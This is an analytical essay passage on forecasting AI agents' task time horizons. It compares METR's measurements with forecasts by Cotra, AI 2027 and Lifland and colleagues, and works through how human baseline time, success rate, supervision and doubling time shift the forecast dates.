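The AI Futures Project has moved away from task duration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

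Such a company would be replacing people who know its projects, so the definition avoids the problem of low-context baselines. It also covers long and short tasks in whatever proportion research requires. But no benchmark can directly show that a company would make this choice, so the forecasters infer the date from other trends. Extrapolating the speed-up that researchers report from AI gives mid-2028, while extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. Their full model, adjusted to match METR's latest estimate of how much AI is accelerating progress at Anthropic, gives a median of February 2027.

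The table also includes a company's claim about run time for comparison. "Skilled outsider" means a professional who is new to the project.

| Forecast or claim | Duration | Human comparison | Success rate | Kind of task | Supervision | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 167 hours of baseline time | Skilled outsider | 50% | Self-contained software tasks | No help during the task | Mid-2028 to mid-2031 |
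| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 200 hours of baseline time | Skilled outsider | 50% | Tasks relevant to AI research | No help during the task | July 2027 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours of baseline time | Skilled outsider | 50% | METR's software tasks | No help during the task | End of 2026 |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours of baseline time | Skilled outsider | 50% | METR's software tasks | No help during the task | End of 2026 |
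| AI 2027, April 2025 | Years of human time | Skilled person, context unclear | 80% | Software tasks | None | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | None | The best human researchers | Not stated | All of a company's AI research | No human researchers | 2027 |
| OpenAI, research intern | "A few days" of human time | Skilled researcher, context unclear | Not stated | Well-defined research tasks | Human direction | September 2026, declared met |
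| OpenAI, automated researcher | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Deep learning and alignment research | Human supervision | March 2028 |
| Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 30 hours of run time | None | Not stated | Complex tasks | Not stated | September 2025, already reached |

The last row shows how easily the measures get mixed up. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Putting Claude Sonnet 4.5's 30-hour run time on the same chart would have appeared to show a thirteenfold increase in less than two months.

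### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasts in baseline time have mostly underestimated how fast the horizon would grow. On METR's November trend, the 50% horizon reaches a work month in about June 2027, a year before the earliest date in the 2025 projection. Cotra's January forecast for the end of the year was also too low. Its median was 24 hours, and it gave a 20% chance of exceeding 40 hours, which the trend line had passed by late November. In an informal poll with 10 to 12 answers per question, METR's staff gave an average probability of 68% to a horizon above 16 hours at the end of 2026 and 29% to one above 32 hours.

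Cotra's March revision seems to have overcorrected. The November trend reaches about 56 hours at the end of December 2026, and 100 hours about three months later. But METR has changed its tasks since March and now includes open-ended ones, so it isn't measuring quite the quantity Cotra forecast. Cotra also doubted that METR could create enough long tasks to measure it.

Some expectations of very fast progress in 2025 were clearly too high. ryan_greenblatt had seen good arguments for a scenario in which the horizon reached eight hours by August, mainly because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5's horizon was a little over a quarter of that. But Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours the following February, so this large overestimate amounted to being only about six months early.

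AI 2027's forecast also ran ahead of measured horizons. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gave GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes. A reply pointed out that AI 2027's superexponential line reached four hours at the end of that year. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of just over one hour, or a little more than two with METR's alternative treatment of short tasks. The ratios in Naam's comparison imply that AI 2027's line was still about three times as high in 2026 as the horizons Naam derived from benchmarks for OpenAI's and Google's models.

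However, AI 2027's prediction of how much AI would speed up AI research was too slow. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. METR's estimate is uncertain, though, and METR would not be surprised if the total speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

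### From an outsider's week to an employee's week

Suppose a forecaster predicts a 40-hour horizon in baseline time, and a company wants to know when agents will manage a task that takes one of its own engineers 40 hours. If the company's task takes an outsider *k* times as long as the engineer, the horizon has to be *k* times as long, and the date moves by

delay = D × log₂ *k*

where *D* is the doubling time. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on a few small issues. If that gap held, a 40-hour baseline horizon would equal only 2.2 to 8 hours of in-context work. Reaching 40 in-context hours would require a baseline horizon of 200 to 720 hours, which is another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. That would take 8 to 15 months if each doubling took 3.6 months, and 16 to 29 months if each took seven.

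By this conversion, METR's 200 hours in July 2027 would be between 11 and 40 hours of an employee's work. A task reported in a headline as "a month of work" would then take the people who would otherwise do it between a day and a half and a week.

But the gap probably doesn't hold for tasks that long, because contractors on the small issues seemed to spend a roughly fixed amount of time learning the project. Eight hours of learning would move the date by only about a month at the faster rate, while 40 hours would move it by one doubling time.

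The delay would be longer if bigger jobs need much more knowledge of the project, and shorter if agents pick up that knowledge faster than people. Without timings for week-long jobs, the figures from the small issues are best treated as a pessimistic case.

### From half the time to four times in five

A manager who has to check every result may not want an agent that fails half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were a quarter to a sixth as long as 50% horizons, and GPT-5's fell in that range. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, roughly 11 times its 80% horizon of just over one hour. At that ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3.6 hours. Reaching 40 hours at 80% would take another 3.5 doublings, or 12 months at the faster rate and 24 at the slower one.

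However, the ratio depends on the method. With METR's alternative treatment of short tasks, the same model's ratio was just over four, which would make the delay about eight months, or 15 months at the slower rate.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a trend similar to that of the 50% and 80% horizons, which would keep the ratio roughly constant. If the ratio keeps growing, the delay between reaching a milestone at 50% and reaching it at 80% will grow too.

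The next table combines the two adjustments. It shows how long each milestone would come after the 50% baseline horizon reaches 40 hours, using a ratio of 11 between the horizons.

| Milestone | Extra doublings | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 in-context hours at 50%, if learning the project takes 8 hours | 0.3 | 1 month | 2 months |
| 40 in-context hours at 50%, if learning takes 40 hours | 1 | 4 months | 7 months |
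| 40 in-context hours at 50%, if outsiders take 5 times as long | 2.3 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 40 in-context hours at 50%, if outsiders take 18 times as long | 4.2 | 15 months | 29 months |
| 40 baseline hours at 80% | 3.5 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 40 in-context hours at 80%, if outsiders take 5 times as long | 5.8 | 21 months | 40 months |
| 40 in-context hours at 80%, if outsiders take 18 times as long | 7.6 | 27 months | 53 months |

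METR's trend line was at about 40 hours in November 2026, so the delays start from then. At the faster rate, if the whole gap applied, an agent would do an employee's full week of work with an 80% success rate between August 2028 and early 2029. If learning the project added only eight hours, the agent would reach that point around the end of 2027.

The success rate matters as much when comparing whole forecasts. On METR's trend, the 50% horizon reaches about 570 hours, or more than three work months, at the end of 2027. If the 50% horizon is 11 times the 80% horizon, the 80% horizon would be about 52 hours. AI 2027 predicted an 80% horizon for that year at tasks that take people years.

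### Calendar time and run time have no fixed conversion

A time horizon describes which tasks an agent can complete, but the calendar duration of a project depends on the organisation around the agent. In METR's imagined schedule for a research paper, a 42-day project included about eight hours of agent work. A programmer who works alone and needs nobody's approval might use the same agent for eight hours and publish the result that evening.

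A longer horizon doesn't shorten the waiting either, though each review may cover a larger piece of work. Someone who wants a calendar date therefore has to estimate the run time, checking time and waiting time for that project.

Run time is no easier to derive. On a task that takes a person 200 hours, an agent five times as fast would run for 40 hours, and one 20 times as fast would run for ten. Either could be the more capable agent. A new model may also need fewer attempts at the same task, so its horizon rises while its run time falls. But if the work includes training an AI model for three days, even an agent that writes code instantly has to run for at least three days.

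The conversion also fails in the other direction. A prediction that agents will "run for a month" by a certain date could come true because of a better harness, cheaper computing or a slower service, even if the model can only complete the same tasks as before.

### What does "unsupervised" mean?

Forecasters often add that agents will work "autonomously" or "without supervision". In METR's tests, people write the instructions and the scoring program, and then nobody helps the agent until it stops. The baseliner gets no help either. For a task of a few hours, this resembles ordinary work, since many employees go that long without talking to a manager.

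For a horizon as long as three years, Thomas Kwa's January notes for METR left open whether the task assumes a manager's usual feedback. Hardly any employer would leave a person without feedback for that long, so a horizon that excludes it is a much stricter standard than human workers meet.

The difference can amount to several doublings. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one working week, and a project requires one working month of labour. With METR's usual slope, the agent has about a 22% chance of completing the project alone. Now suppose a manager divides the project into four week-long pieces, checks each attempt and asks for another if it is wrong. If attempts are independent and the manager catches every error, the agent will finish after an average of eight attempts in total.

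The agent would need two more doublings to have a 50% chance of finishing the whole month's work alone, which would take seven months at METR's current rate and 14 at the older one. So a forecaster who assumes a weekly review could reasonably give a date seven months earlier than one who assumes no review, even if they agree about the technology.

The calculation overestimates how well the supervised agent would do. Agents tend to pass some tasks every time and fail others every time, so another attempt at the same piece may not help. Managers also miss errors, and dividing up a project can be hard. But even half an hour of checking a day would take only about ten hours over the month, so a company might gladly use an agent that needs it.

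OpenAI's goals allow for this kind of help. The research intern works "under human direction", which could mean that a person chooses the task and reads the result, or corrects the agent every hour. In OpenAI's September data, researchers intervened in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that completes a three-day task after several such corrections is useful, but it has done less of the work itself than the human baseline time implies.

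The superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues forecast is at the opposite extreme, because the company would no longer have human researchers to correct it. This is one reason their date can't simply be placed on METR's curve. An AI with a horizon of several years might still need someone to tell it which questions matter, and a team of AIs with shorter horizons might manage without human researchers if they could check one another's work.

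### When is the growth rate enough?

METR usually responds to doubts about its human times by saying that the trend matters more than any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend's slope than in any particular model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks raises or lowers all the horizons together. They argue that even if the horizons were off by a factor of ten, it would take under a decade for agents to complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

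Later work also suggests that the doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, a shared error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time hardly changed. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimated horizons on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and found a doubling time of 4.8 months, just inside METR's latest interval for that figure.

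The horizon lengths agree much less. On WeirdML, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 38 hours, three times METR's estimate, and GPT-5's was 14.5 hours, more than six times METR's original figure. GPT-5.2 was past 24 hours on WeirdML in December 2025, but two months later the newer Opus 4.6 reached only half of that on METR's tasks. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the pace of progress and still disagree about whether an agent capable of a three-day task already existed.

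A forecast of how much longer agents' tasks will be in a year depends almost entirely on the growth rate. A forecast of when agents will reach a particular threshold, such as a 40-hour job for someone who knows the project, also depends on their current time horizon, and so on which measure of human time the forecaster uses. The choice of measure shifts the date by fewer months when progress is faster. By the formula above, a tenfold difference between two measures moves the date by 23 months if horizons double every seven months, but by only 12 months if they double every 3.6 months.

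At the current pace, small corrections to time horizons barely change forecast dates. METR's March 2026 correction, which cut recent horizons by up to 20%, would delay a milestone by little more than a month. A 2.3-fold error would move it by about four months.

For forecasts of tasks that take days or weeks, a plausible error in the human times, and so in the level, matters more than the exact doubling time. The doubling time matters more for tasks that take years, because its effect grows with each doubling. If it is 4.9 months instead of 3.6, every doubling adds 1.3 months to the date. After a little more than three doublings, at roughly 400 hours if the starting point is 43, this adds up to more than the four months from a 2.3-fold error in the level.

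The growth rate could also change when horizons reach these lengths. Fithian's results for short tasks show that multiplying human time by the same factor doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. If tasks of several weeks are mostly bundles of shorter ones, as Cotra suspects, horizons could rise quickly once agents can do the shorter ones. If the longer tasks instead require much more judgment about what to do, horizons could stall at these lengths, even if agents kept improving at the shorter tasks that make up most of the evidence for the trend.
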